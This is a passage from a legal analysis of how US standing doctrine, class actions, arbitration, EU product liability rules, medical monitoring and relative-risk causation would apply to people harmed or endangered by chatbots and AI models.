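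A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous court put the test more mildly, saying that a future injury is enough if it is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will happen. The plaintiff, an anti-abortion group, wanted to criticise politicians without being punished under an Ohio law against false campaign statements, and had already faced one complaint. Anyone who knew of a supposed breach could file a complaint, and the court thought this made the threat of enforcement more credible because political opponents might well do so.

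*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website that published inaccurate profiles of people. The court accepted that a risk of real harm could sometimes count as a concrete injury, and it sent the case back to a lower court to consider how great the risk was. Because Robins was seeking damages, Thomas argued that *TransUnion* had rewritten *Spokeo* by letting plaintiffs rely on a risk of harm only when they seek an injunction.

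None of these opinions gives a percentage or explains whether a very grave harm can make up for a low probability. That second point matters most for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

### Stolen data

Data breach cases have given lower courts the most experience with claims based on risk, because customers often sue before a thief has used their details. *Adding Insult to Injury*, by Hebert, Onderdonk and colleagues, describes a long-running split over these cases among the regional federal appeals courts. Many courts cited *Clapper* and dismissed such claims, as the Fourth Circuit did in *Beck v. McDonald* (2017). The Seventh Circuit let one continue in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015). It pointed out that a victim who waits for fraud to happen will have a more certain injury but may find it harder to trace the fraud to that breach.

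In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, adopted three factors: whether thieves targeted the data, whether anyone has misused any of it, and whether that type of data is easily used for fraud. Hebert and colleagues found that *TransUnion* did not end the confusion, with some courts citing it to dismiss breach cases and others to let them proceed.

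Two appeals courts have since let data breach victims sue for damages. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), after hackers had posted employees' records on the dark web, the Third Circuit held that a substantial risk of identity theft was enough to sue if it had already caused distress or expense. Kavanaugh had left that possibility open in his footnote. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit held that the exposure of a woman's Social Security number was itself an injury, because it resembled the old tort of publicising private facts.

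A user who fears that a chatbot may harm her could use the same reasoning. If misuse of one customer's data is evidence of the risk to the rest, then proof that a model has harmed some users should be evidence of the risk to others like them. Her case would still be weaker than a breach victim's, because she could point only to the model's general tendency to cause harm. A breach victim can point to a theft on a particular day, and a hacker who steals Social Security numbers usually means to use them against their owners.

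### Organisations cannot spend their way in

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) makes it difficult for groups that study AI risks to sue in federal court, though they might seem better placed to do so than any single user. Four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors, none of whom prescribed or used the abortion drug mifepristone, challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that had made it easier to obtain. The associations argued that the FDA had forced them to run their own studies, draft petitions and educate the public, which took money away from their other work.

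All nine justices rejected the argument. Kavanaugh, writing again, held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something that has not otherwise injured it. If it could, any group could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar to oppose it. The associations relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing charity sued a landlord who had lied to the charity's Black employees about which flats were available. Kavanaugh distinguished that case because the lies had directly interfered with the charity's counselling service for people looking for homes. He likened the charity to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying it with defective goods.

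A nonprofit that tests AI models and publishes warnings is in the position of the medical associations. A charity would be much closer to the organisation in *Havens* if it used a model to answer calls from homeless people and discovered that the model had been sending them to shelters that did not exist. Membership organisations can also sue on behalf of a member who would have standing personally, although Thomas wrote separately to question that rule as well.

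The doctors argued that the FDA's decisions would leave them treating more patients with complications, but Kavanaugh found that link too speculative and too remote. If it were enough to sue, he wrote, a doctor could challenge a higher speed limit because of the extra crash victims. An emergency physician who sued because she expected a chatbot to cause more cases of psychosis would presumably lose for the same reason. The plaintiffs' side also suggested that perhaps nobody else could challenge the FDA. Kavanaugh replied that this was no reason to let them do so, because the Constitution leaves some questions to politics.

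### Classes that include uninjured people

*TransUnion* held that every class member needs standing to collect damages, but did not decide when a court must check. A court might have to check before certifying the class, which allows one suit to represent everyone, or it might be able to wait until damages are paid. The timing matters a lot in a suit over a model with millions of users, most of whom it has probably not harmed.

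The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Laboratory Corp. of America v. Davis* (2025) but did not settle it. Blind patients had sued the medical testing company Labcorp because they could not use its self-service check-in kiosks. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court declines to decide key class certification issue* (2025) puts the potential damages at up to $500 million a year. Howe (2025) explains in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards* that the trial court had approved two definitions of the class. The broader one could have included blind visitors who had never known about the kiosks or wanted to use them. But Labcorp had appealed only the narrower one, which left such people out, and the justices dismissed the case without a ruling.

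Kavanaugh alone dissented. He would have held that federal courts may not certify a damages class containing both injured and uninjured people. The rules require the questions class members share to predominate over their individual ones, and he thought that in such a class they would not. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Avoids Class Action Review Due to Mootness Concerns* (2025) quotes his concern that overbroad classes pressure businesses to settle. That is a fair worry when a company faces $500 million a year. But a strict version of his rule would be hard on users of an AI model, who may need the company's records to find out which of them were harmed and cannot always get those records before certification.

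### Four plaintiffs

In the first example, a shopping assistant agrees with a woman too readily and leads her to overpay by three dollars. Losing money is a concrete injury however small the amount, so she has standing to seek damages. An injunction is harder to get, because she must show that she is likely to be overcharged again, and she may no longer trust the assistant enough to be misled. If she sues on behalf of all ten million users, those who paid a fair price can recover nothing. Even with standing, she needs a consumer protection statute or some other law that covers her loss.

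The second plaintiff is one of the 1,100 chatbot users with a history of mental illness who had a breakdown, 1,000 of whom would have had one without the chatbot. His injury is concrete. Standing also requires that the defendant probably caused it, but if his complaint quotes the chatbot confirming his delusions, he should survive a motion to dismiss. But by trial he will need evidence of causation, and based on the population figures alone, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is only 9%.

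A user from the same group who has not had a breakdown would have a weaker case. The chatbot adds 100 breakdowns per million such users each year, so her own extra risk is one in 10,000 a year. She cannot get damages for that risk, and a judge would probably not consider it substantial enough for an injunction, especially since she could stop using the chatbot.

Finally, suppose a resident of Chicago learns that a newly released model can help novices make a known pathogen. Nobody has yet used it that way, so she cannot get damages. To get an injunction, she would have to show a substantial risk that someone will get past the model's safeguards, make the pathogen, release it and infect her. Kavanaugh wrote in the mifepristone case that plaintiffs generally cannot rely on guesses about what independent people will choose to do, and the danger here depends entirely on such a choice. Even if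 she got past that objection, the developer might answer that a rival's model offers the same help, so an order against one company would not protect her. She would almost certainly fail, though a state government might do a little better, since the Supreme Court gave states some leeway over climate change in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

### State courts

Because Article III limits only federal courts, Thomas suggested in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's victory might end up hurting it. Congress can still create rights for people who have suffered no concrete harm, and state courts may be able to enforce them. A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court, but not if the federal court would have no power to hear it. A company that argues nobody was injured may therefore send its own case back to state court. According to National Law Review, counsel for the Labcorp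 patients similarly argued that if a federal class leaves out uninjured people, a company that wins could face the same claims from them in state court.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* predicted that some plaintiffs would prefer state courts after *TransUnion*. The main AI suits are in state courts, though not all for the same reason. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could satisfy Article III, as Megan Garcia's suit in a Florida federal court showed, and their claims rely on state tort law anyway. A state court matters far more to plaintiffs who act for the public or who want to stop a danger before it injures anyone.

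Many state courts, however, have adopted something like the federal test by choice. California's constitution has no equivalent of Article III, but private plaintiffs can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) only if they have lost money or property. The Chicago resident would also need to show that the developer broke a rule of state law, and tort law usually has its own injury requirement.

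## Tyres and pacemakers: defects that have not yet caused a failure

Tort law's injury requirement is a particular problem for owners of a product that may fail but has not. The best-known American case on the subject arose after Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers failed unusually often in the late 1990s. Firestone recalled some of the tyres in August 2000, while the federal road safety agency was investigating, and Firestone and Ford replaced more in 2001. Many people sued over injuries and deaths. Others, whose tyres had worked properly, sued because they believed the risk of failure had lowered their cars' resale value.

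A trial judge in Indianapolis certified two nationwide classes, covering more than 60 million tyres and 3 million vehicles. The Seventh Circuit reversed that order in *In the Matter of Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc., Tires Products Liability Litigation* (2002). Judge Frank Easterbrook expected anyone with a physical injury to opt out and sue separately, leaving only people whose tyres had not failed. He wrote that "No injury, no tort, is an ingredient of every state's law."

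The owners had tried to avoid this rule by suing for breach of warranty and consumer fraud. Easterbrook answered with an example in which a company sells 1,000 widgets for $10,000 each, 1% of them fail, and each failure costs the buyer $50,000. The ten injured buyers can recover $500,000, which is the whole loss. If the other 990 could also recover $500 each because the risk had made their widgets worth less, they would collect another $495,000, and the company would pay almost twice the cost of the harm. Easterbrook thought the law could sensibly award $500 to every buyer or $50,000 to every injured buyer, but not both.

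Easterbrook's arithmetic assumes that injured buyers recover in full, which victims of a statistical harm often cannot do. In the earlier example, a chatbot causes 100 extra breakdowns among a million users, but nobody can tell which users had them because of the chatbot. If each extra breakdown costs $50,000, the total loss is $5 million, or $5 per user. If the developer paid every user $5, it would pay for the harm exactly once. Easterbrook's reasoning therefore supports compensation for risk when nobody can identify the injured, although the 100 people harmed would get only $5 each.

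The classes also failed because state laws differ. The trial judge had applied the law of each company's home state, Michigan for Ford and Tennessee for Firestone. Easterbrook held that a buyer who pays too much suffers the loss where she buys the car, so the case would require the laws of all fifty states and several territories. He thought even a single-state class would be unmanageable. The tyres came in 67 specifications, about a fifth of the Explorers had left the factory without Firestone tyres, and the failure rate may have been higher in Arizona than in Alaska. He preferred to leave the problem to the road safety agency and to lawsuits by injured people.

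### The overpayment theory

Other plaintiffs have had more success with the owners' argument, now usually called the overpayment theory. Under this theory, a buyer who paid the price of a safe product but got a riskier one lost the difference on the day of the sale, even if the product never fails. The theory is attractive after *TransUnion* because plaintiffs can seek damages in federal court for lost money but not for a risk of harm.

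Most of the federal appeals courts that have considered the theory accept it, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Speerly v. General Motors* (2025). *Speerly* cites a First Circuit case about Evenflo child car seats. The First Circuit let parents sue even over a seat "that performs adequately and does not cause any physical or emotional injury", as quoted in Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Holds Alleged Overpayment Enough for Article III Standing* (2022). Evenflo had argued that the parents would have bought its seats anyway because the law requires car seats. The judges replied that the parents might have kept using older ones.

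Tushnet (2022) points out in *Overpayment is injury for Article III purposes, for now* that the parents could seek money but not an injunction. A buyer who has already overpaid has lost money, and an order about future sales would not give it back. Under *TransUnion*, by contrast, someone who faces a mere risk of harm can seek an injunction but not money.

Some courts require the defect to have shown itself in the plaintiff's own product. The Eighth Circuit's *Glasscock v. Sig Sauer, Inc.* concerned the P320, a pistol sold in some versions without a manual safety. Joshua Glasscock argued that this, together with a light trigger and the gun's readiness to fire once loaded, made every such pistol dangerous. His own had never gone off by accident. In July 2026 the court ordered the dismissal of his class action, holding that a design which merely predisposes a gun to misfire does not injure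 an owner whose gun has not misfired. It called his argument that he had overpaid for the pistol "wholly speculative". It distinguished an earlier case about plumbing fittings because those fittings had allegedly cracked in every house, including those that had not yet leaked.

Some courts are hard to place on either side. *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, a defence-side survey by Nassihi, Mallow and colleagues (2025), lists the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, among the courts that reject pure overpayment claims, while the judicial survey in *Speerly* cites one of its car cases as accepting them. The Fifth Circuit has been less receptive to airline passengers. Bush Seyferth's *Boeing Opinion Strikes Blow Against Overpayment Theory* (2023) describes a suit by people who had flown safely on Boeing's 737 MAX 8 before regulators grounded it, and who said their tickets had been worth less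 than they paid. The judges refused to assume that Southwest Airlines would have kept selling seats on the plane if the defect had been known. Covington's *Overpayment Claims Don't Always Fly* (2026) reports that the same court reaffirmed the limits of the overpayment theory in April 2026, in another suit by Southwest customers.

### Thirteen cents

Like those passengers, a chatbot subscriber buys a service that she uses up and cannot resell. But she may find it easier to show that the defect affected her. If a model flatters nearly everyone, she can look for examples in her own transcripts, which makes her case more like the cracked plumbing than the pistol.

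A latent capability is much more like the pistol, and a subscriber would also have trouble explaining why it made the model worth less to her. A dangerous tyre is worth less to its buyer because she may be in the car when it bursts. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the danger falls mainly on strangers, and a subscriber who uses it to plan meals gets the same help whether or not it has that capability.

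Even a good overpayment claim may be worth very little. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was live for about four days, and four days of a $20 monthly subscription cost roughly $2.67. If subscribers would have paid 5% less for the flattering version, each lost about 13 cents. Ten million subscribers would have lost $1.3 million in total, a small sum for a company with OpenAI's revenue.

The 5% would also be hard to prove. Experts often estimate such figures by asking consumers what they would pay for a product with and without the defect. Since OpenAI's early testers seemed to like the update, a survey might find that people would pay more for the flattering version. The overpayment theory measures what buyers want, and with flattery that can differ from what is good for them. People who use ChatGPT for free have an even weaker claim because they paid nothing. They could argue that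 they gave their personal data instead of money, but they would have to prove how much less data a safer chatbot would have required.

### Certifying a class of users

Nobody would sue alone over 13 cents, so plaintiffs would need a class action. To bring one in federal court, they must show that the class is large, that its members share a question of law or fact, and that their representatives have typical claims and will protect the others' interests. If they seek damages, the shared questions must also predominate over individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives.

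*Speerly* shows how demanding these rules can be. General Motors had sold cars whose eight-speed automatic transmissions sometimes shuddered or lurched. The trial judge certified 26 statewide subclasses, covering 59 claims and about 800,000 buyers. In June 2025 the Sixth Circuit threw out the certification by nine votes to seven. It held that a shared question must have "a yes-or-no answer for the class in one stroke". The shuddering and the lurching had separate causes, and some drivers had noticed neither. Walters, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, read the decision as requiring a separate analysis of each claim in each state. On that reading, splitting a national class into state classes does not by itself solve the problem that defeated the Firestone owners.

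AI users have one clear advantage over both groups. Everyone who used a particular version of a model used the same weights, whereas the Firestone class combined 67 kinds of tyre. A jury could therefore use the developer's own test results to decide, once for all of those users, whether a training change made that version more sycophantic than the one before.

The same model can affect users differently. Some users turn on a memory feature, and a person who asks for recipes gives a chatbot less opportunity to confirm a delusion than one who asks whether the neighbours are spying on him. A class that covers a whole year might also include users of several versions of the model. An overpayment claim avoids most of these differences because subscribers on the same plan paid the same price, whatever the model said to them. But in a court that requires proof that the defect manifested, lawyers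 would have to examine individual transcripts.

The developer's terms of use might help with differences in state law. Easterbrook noted that a contract can specify which state's law governs it, and OpenAI's 2025 terms for US users specified California law. A judge might then apply California law to subscribers across the country, at least to their contract claims.

Users who want a developer to change a model, not pay them, can seek a different type of class, in which shared questions need not predominate. Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reaffirmed that only one member of such a class needs standing. That member would still have to show a continuing risk to herself, which is as hard for a subscriber as for the overcharged shopper.

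### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

The terms of use can also prevent a class action. OpenAI's 2025 terms required US users to take disputes to arbitration, where a privately hired decision-maker replaces the court, unless they opted out within 30 days of opening an account. Users also gave up the right to join a class action. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months.

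The US Supreme Court has made such clauses hard to challenge. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a California couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts often refused to enforce class waivers in consumer contracts, because the waivers could let a company cheat large numbers of people out of small sums. The justices held, 5–4, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode this rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, they enforced a waiver against merchants who would each have had to spend more on expert evidence than they could win. A subscriber who has lost 13 cents has even less to gain from suing alone than the couple or the merchants did.

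A user may be bound by arbitration terms without clicking "I agree". Covington's *Inside Class Actions* describes a Colorado federal court's ruling that prominent signs about arbitration at a car park could bar a driver from bringing a class action, although he had never expressly consented.

Lawyers have found a partial answer in mass arbitration, where they file thousands of individual claims at once. The company usually has to pay a fee for each claim, so the fees alone can put it under pressure. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 claims from users of its Echo speakers. The tactic works best when a statute entitles each person to a fixed sum, since lawyers have little reason to file claims worth a few cents each.

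These clauses generally do not bind strangers whom the model harms, because strangers never agreed to them. They also do not bind public enforcers. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer. California's highest court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a company cannot make customers give up the right to seek an injunction that protects the general public.

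### Pacemakers in the European Court of Justice

Under European law, some owners of suspect products have fared better than the Firestone owners. In July 2005 the medical device company Guidant, which later became part of Boston Scientific, wrote to doctors about two models of pacemaker. A part that sealed the device could gradually decay and drain the battery without warning. Guidant suggested that doctors consider replacing the pacemakers and offered free new ones to patients who depended on them.

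Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced that autumn, and the old ones were destroyed before anyone had tested them, so nobody could show that either had been faulty. The patients' public health insurer sued for the implantation costs, €2,655 for one patient and €5,914 for the other. A second insurer sued over a defibrillator, a device that shocks a dangerously irregular heartbeat back into rhythm. Guidant had warned that a magnetic switch in that model could stick and stop the device from working, but had advised doctors only to turn off the magnet function.

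The EU's 1985 product liability rules made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective under these rules if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice how to apply them. The European court held in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015) that people can expect an especially high level of safety from pacemakers and defibrillators because the patients who rely on them are so vulnerable. If devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat them all as defective without proof that any particular one is faulty.

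An insurer could also recover the cost of replacement surgery if the operation was necessary to remove the defect. The judges interpreted "damage caused by death or personal injury" broadly enough to include this cost. They found that the pacemaker operations qualified, but left the German courts to decide whether turning off the defibrillator's magnet function would have been enough to remove its defect.

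The risk did not have to be large in absolute terms. According to Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015), the pacemakers were 17 to 20 times as likely as normal to develop the defect, while only four of 46,000 defibrillators had failed. The German court sent the defibrillator case back for further findings on whether the patient had needed surgery.

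Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied. Hunton & Williams complained in *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015) that its wording could cover any product, including a line of home thermostats with a 1% chance of misreading the temperature. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, thought the Court had limited the ruling to products with special functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. West's reading fits the judgment better, since the Court tied its reasoning to devices "such as" pacemakers and to the patients' vulnerability.

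On that reading, a chatbot sold as a companion for people in mental distress would be a better candidate than a general assistant. Proof about the group would also be stronger than it was for the pacemakers, because copies of a model have identical weights, while parts decay at different speeds. In the earlier example of two chatbots that respond differently to suicidal users, one chatbot's rate was almost eighty times the other's, compared with 17 to 20 times in the pacemaker case.

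The ruling on costs would help chatbot users much less. A patient needs surgery to replace a defective pacemaker, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and the user pays nothing. Such a fix is more like turning off the magnet function. A user might have to pay for treatment after a harmful series of conversations, but she would then be claiming for an injury rather than only a risk.

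### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, updates the 1985 rules. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial software update can count as a new product. Member states must write the directive into their own law.

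The new rules count software as a product, a point the parties in the OpenAI suits in San Francisco still dispute. The rules cover AI systems that people use through the cloud, whether or not they pay, as long as the supplier acts commercially. Free users of ChatGPT are therefore covered, although they have no overpayment claim in the United States. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

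Information, however, is not a product. In a 2021 case, the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed bad health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The families of injured users would point to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, which state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This seems the better argument when the complaint concerns a model's general disposition rather than one wrong fact, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

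The recitals also draw on *Boston Scientific*, stating that a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This is narrower than the judgment in one respect, because the Court had required only a potential defect in the group. The rule also appears in a passage about life-sustaining medical devices, which leaves room for the old argument about whether it covers other products. For AI, the most natural equivalent of a production series is a model version.

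Claimants get substantial help with evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When a case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works.

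Another rule may help victims of statistical harm. If a claimant has proved the defect and suffered the kind of damage typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Someone who had a breakdown after a chatbot confirmed his delusions might qualify. But the company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that most such breakdowns would have happened without the chatbot. The claimant would then need more evidence, such as a transcript showing his condition getting worse as the chatbot encouraged him.

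Developers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product, although member states may remove it in some cases. This could protect a developer surprised by a new disposition in its model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the protection would not last long, because the developer still controls the model after others discover the problem.

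The directive's largest restriction is on the types of damage it covers, which are death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination, unless another law provides for them. A shopper who overpays by three dollars cannot claim under it, and neither can a person who only faces a risk, except perhaps for replacement costs like those in the pacemaker case. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to people the directive does cover, so a $100 cap would not affect their claims.

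In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran treats both directives as official recognition of a gap in liability for AI harms. The AI Liability Directive would still have required claimants to show damage, so it would have done little for someone exposed to a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

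## Toxic exposure: medical monitoring and statistical proof of causation

In the pacemaker case, an insurer recovered the cost of surgery although nobody could show that the patients' own devices were faulty. Similarly, some American courts make polluters pay for medical monitoring of people who have drunk or breathed something toxic but are not ill. The monitoring consists of regular tests so that doctors can catch any disease early.

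### Contaminated wells

In 1972 Jackson Township, New Jersey, opened a landfill and failed to control what people dumped there. Chemicals seeped into nearby wells, and some residents drank the water for up to six years. Experts identified twelve chemicals, including four known carcinogens. A jury awarded 339 residents about $15.9 million. Of that, $8.2 million was for yearly medical examinations, or roughly $24,000 per resident.

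The residents had also sought damages for their higher risk of disease. Their toxicologist was sure the risk had risen but could not say by how much, because nobody knew how the chemicals acted in combination. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected this claim because a jury would have had to put a price on diseases that might never occur. But it restored the $8.2 million for medical examinations, which a lower appeals court had struck out, because the examinations had a definite cost and the residents would not have needed them if the township had run its landfill properly.

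The judges borrowed an example from a case about a plane crash. A man on a motorbike runs a red light and knocks over a pedestrian, who lands on his head. Doctors order expensive tests, which find nothing wrong. Most people would expect the rider to pay for the tests, even though the pedestrian was unhurt.

To recover the cost of medical monitoring in New Jersey, plaintiffs need expert evidence about the extent of their exposure, the toxicity of the chemicals, the seriousness of the possible diseases, the increase in risk and the value of early diagnosis. Even a slight increase in risk may be enough if the other factors are strong. The court also hoped to deter polluters, who might otherwise expect to escape liability because cancer patients often cannot prove decades later that contaminated water caused their disease.

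The Supreme Court of California adopted a very similar test in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber* (1993). The tyre company had sent prohibited waste to a landfill, and toxic chemicals had reached the wells of four people nearby. To recover the cost of medical monitoring, they had to show that the need for it was a reasonably certain result of the exposure, but not that they would probably develop cancer. Firestone did not have to pay for check-ups that everyone should have anyway. The court set a stricter rule for emotional distress, under which someone who sues in negligence over a fear of cancer must generally show that she is more likely than not to get it.

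### An asbestos worker and two refusals

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railroad, was exposed to asbestos dust for about an hour each working day for three years. One of his experts estimated that the exposure added between 1% and 5% to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos-related disease. The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley sued under a federal law for injured railway workers and asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, to pay for tests.

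In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), seven of nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to let Buckley, a healthy worker exposed to asbestos, recover a lump sum for medical monitoring. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that a group representing asbestos manufacturers had settled with injured people for an average of about $12,500, far less than Buckley wanted. Tens of millions of Americans had come into contact with substances that might justify some monitoring, and their claims could use up money that sick people needed. Breyer also thought courts would struggle to decide which tests a worker needed only because of the exposure. Buckley's own expert had conceded that the American Cancer Society already recommended regular screening for colon cancer.

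Breyer also objected that a lump sum would go even to people whose employer or insurer would have paid for the tests. A fund that pays for tests as people have them would largely avoid this, and the New Jersey court had recommended such a fund for future cases. Breyer rejected only the lump sum and did not decide whether the federal law allowed something narrower.

Some state courts have gone further and rejected monitoring for people without an injury or illness. Alabama's highest court did so in 2001, relying on *Metro-North*, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in a later brief. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Baker v. Croda Inc* (2023) concerned people living near a chemical plant that released ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that they were up to four times as likely as the average American to develop cancer. The court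 held that a higher risk is not an injury until it produces a physical disease. In Delaware the time limit for suing starts only when symptoms appear, so residents who fall ill can still sue. The judges thought the legislature was better placed to decide who should qualify for monitoring and whether a fund should pay for it.

In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics Corporation* (2023), the New Hampshire Supreme Court reached the same result for people whose drinking water allegedly contained PFOA, an industrial chemical, from a factory in Merrimack. It relied on its own 1941 decision, in which it had said it would be absurd to give twenty people endangered by a careless act a right to sue that would "evaporate" once the danger had passed. The court also thought the plaintiffs had confused an injury with the damages that compensate for it. In 2020, the state legislature passed a bill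 to allow monitoring claims without a present injury, but the governor vetoed it.

The examples of the twenty people and of Justice Kavanaugh's reckless driver in *TransUnion* are poor guides to slow diseases, because the danger lasts for years and the tests cost money in the meantime. Delaware's approach, which lets people sue once they become ill, is better, but it helps only those who can prove what caused their cancer.

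### Monitoring for chatbot users

A chatbot user might sue for regular psychiatric assessments after months of conversations that encouraged delusions. She would have transcripts to prove her exposure, and early treatment of psychosis is valuable. It would be harder to show how much the chatbot had raised her risk, and in Delaware or New Hampshire she would lose no matter how large the increase was.

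Courts have also considered monitoring for users of a consumer product. A class of West Virginia smokers sought to make cigarette makers fund a programme to detect lung cancer and chronic lung disease, but a jury ruled against them and the state's highest court upheld the verdict (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023). In *Lockheed Martin v. Superior Court* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that residents whose water had been contaminated with toxic chemicals could in principle bring monitoring claims as a class, but that these residents had not shown that their common questions predominated over individual ones. A class of chatbot users could face the same difficulty, because they differ at least as much as people who drank different amounts of polluted water.

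Medical monitoring does not help when the danger is a latent capability, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, because doctors cannot examine the public for early signs of an attack that has not happened.

### Relative risk and the probability of causation

A person who is already ill has an injury and needs to prove its cause. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written to help judges with scientific evidence, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) distinguish general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses general causation. Courts often apply its results to specific causation too, using a short calculation.

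Relative risk (RR) is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. Suppose the RR is 3. Of every three cases in the exposed group, one would have happened anyway and two are extra, so the chance that the exposure caused any given case is two in three. In general:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

At an RR of 2 the probability is 50%, so a plaintiff who relies only on population figures needs an RR above 2. A federal court stated this rule in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed a paralysing illness after swine flu vaccination (quoted in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*). Not every court applies it so strictly. In suits over radiation from the Three Mile Island and Hanford nuclear sites, appeals courts overturned rulings that had used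 a "doubling dose".

The rule makes the Delaware decision look odd. If the fourfold estimate was right for a resident who later developed cancer, the probability that the gas had caused it would be 75%. She would then have a strong case on causation, but before she became ill she could not have used the same estimate to get a test that might have caught the cancer early.

### An example with 2,000 victims

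Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and it raises the yearly rate of a serious psychiatric condition among them from 10 to 12 per 100,000. The number who develop the condition each year then rises from 10,000 to 12,000. The relative risk (RR) is 1.2, and the probability of causation is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or one in six.

Like the 1,100 people in the earlier example, all 12,000 would lose on these figures alone, and the company would owe nothing for the 2,000 it had harmed.

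The calculation assumes that the two groups are alike in everything relevant except their use of the chatbot, that the average increase applies to the person suing, and that the exposure works only by adding new cases. The last assumption is easy to overlook. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland complained that experts often treat the share of extra cases as the probability of causation, and that this error had entered judicial precedents and legislation. Greenland and Robins had shown that an exposure can contribute to many more cases than the extra ones.

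A chatbot could bring forward a breakdown that would otherwise have come later in the same year. The yearly total would not change, but the user would have been ill for longer. A chatbot could also help some users while it harms others. Suppose it prevents 1,000 of the original 10,000 cases and causes 3,000 new ones. The total is still 12,000 and the RR is still 1.2, but the chance that the chatbot caused any given case is now one in four. The formula therefore tends to understate the probability of causation, and when a harmed user sues, the developer benefits from the cases its product prevented.

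Averages can also hide a vulnerable group. If all 2,000 extra cases occur among 5 million very heavy users, that group has 2,500 cases where 500 would be normal. Its RR is 5 and the probability of causation is 80%, so all 2,500 could meet the usual standard. Screening only the heavy users would also be much cheaper. At $200 a person, it would cost $1 billion, or $500,000 for each extra case, compared with $20 billion, or $10 million for each extra case, to screen all 100 million users. The company would probably reply that heavy use might be a symptom, because people who are becoming ill use chatbots more. Plaintiffs could answer with evidence that the heavy use came first, but they would need the company's data to find it.

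### Proportional liability

Courts could instead make a company pay for the share of the disease that it probably caused. In the example, each of the 12,000 sufferers would receive one-sixth of their loss. If each loss is worth $300,000, each person would get $50,000 and the company would pay $600 million, the full cost of 2,000 cases. The table below compares this with the ordinary rule at several levels of risk, assuming that everyone who becomes ill sues and relies only on population figures.

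| Yearly cases per 100,000 users | RR | Probability of causation | Cost of the extra cases | Company pays under "more likely than not" | Company pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 17% | $0.6 billion | Nothing | $0.6 billion |
| 19 | 1.9 | 47% | $2.7 billion | Nothing | $2.7 billion |
| 21 | 2.1 | 52% | $3.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
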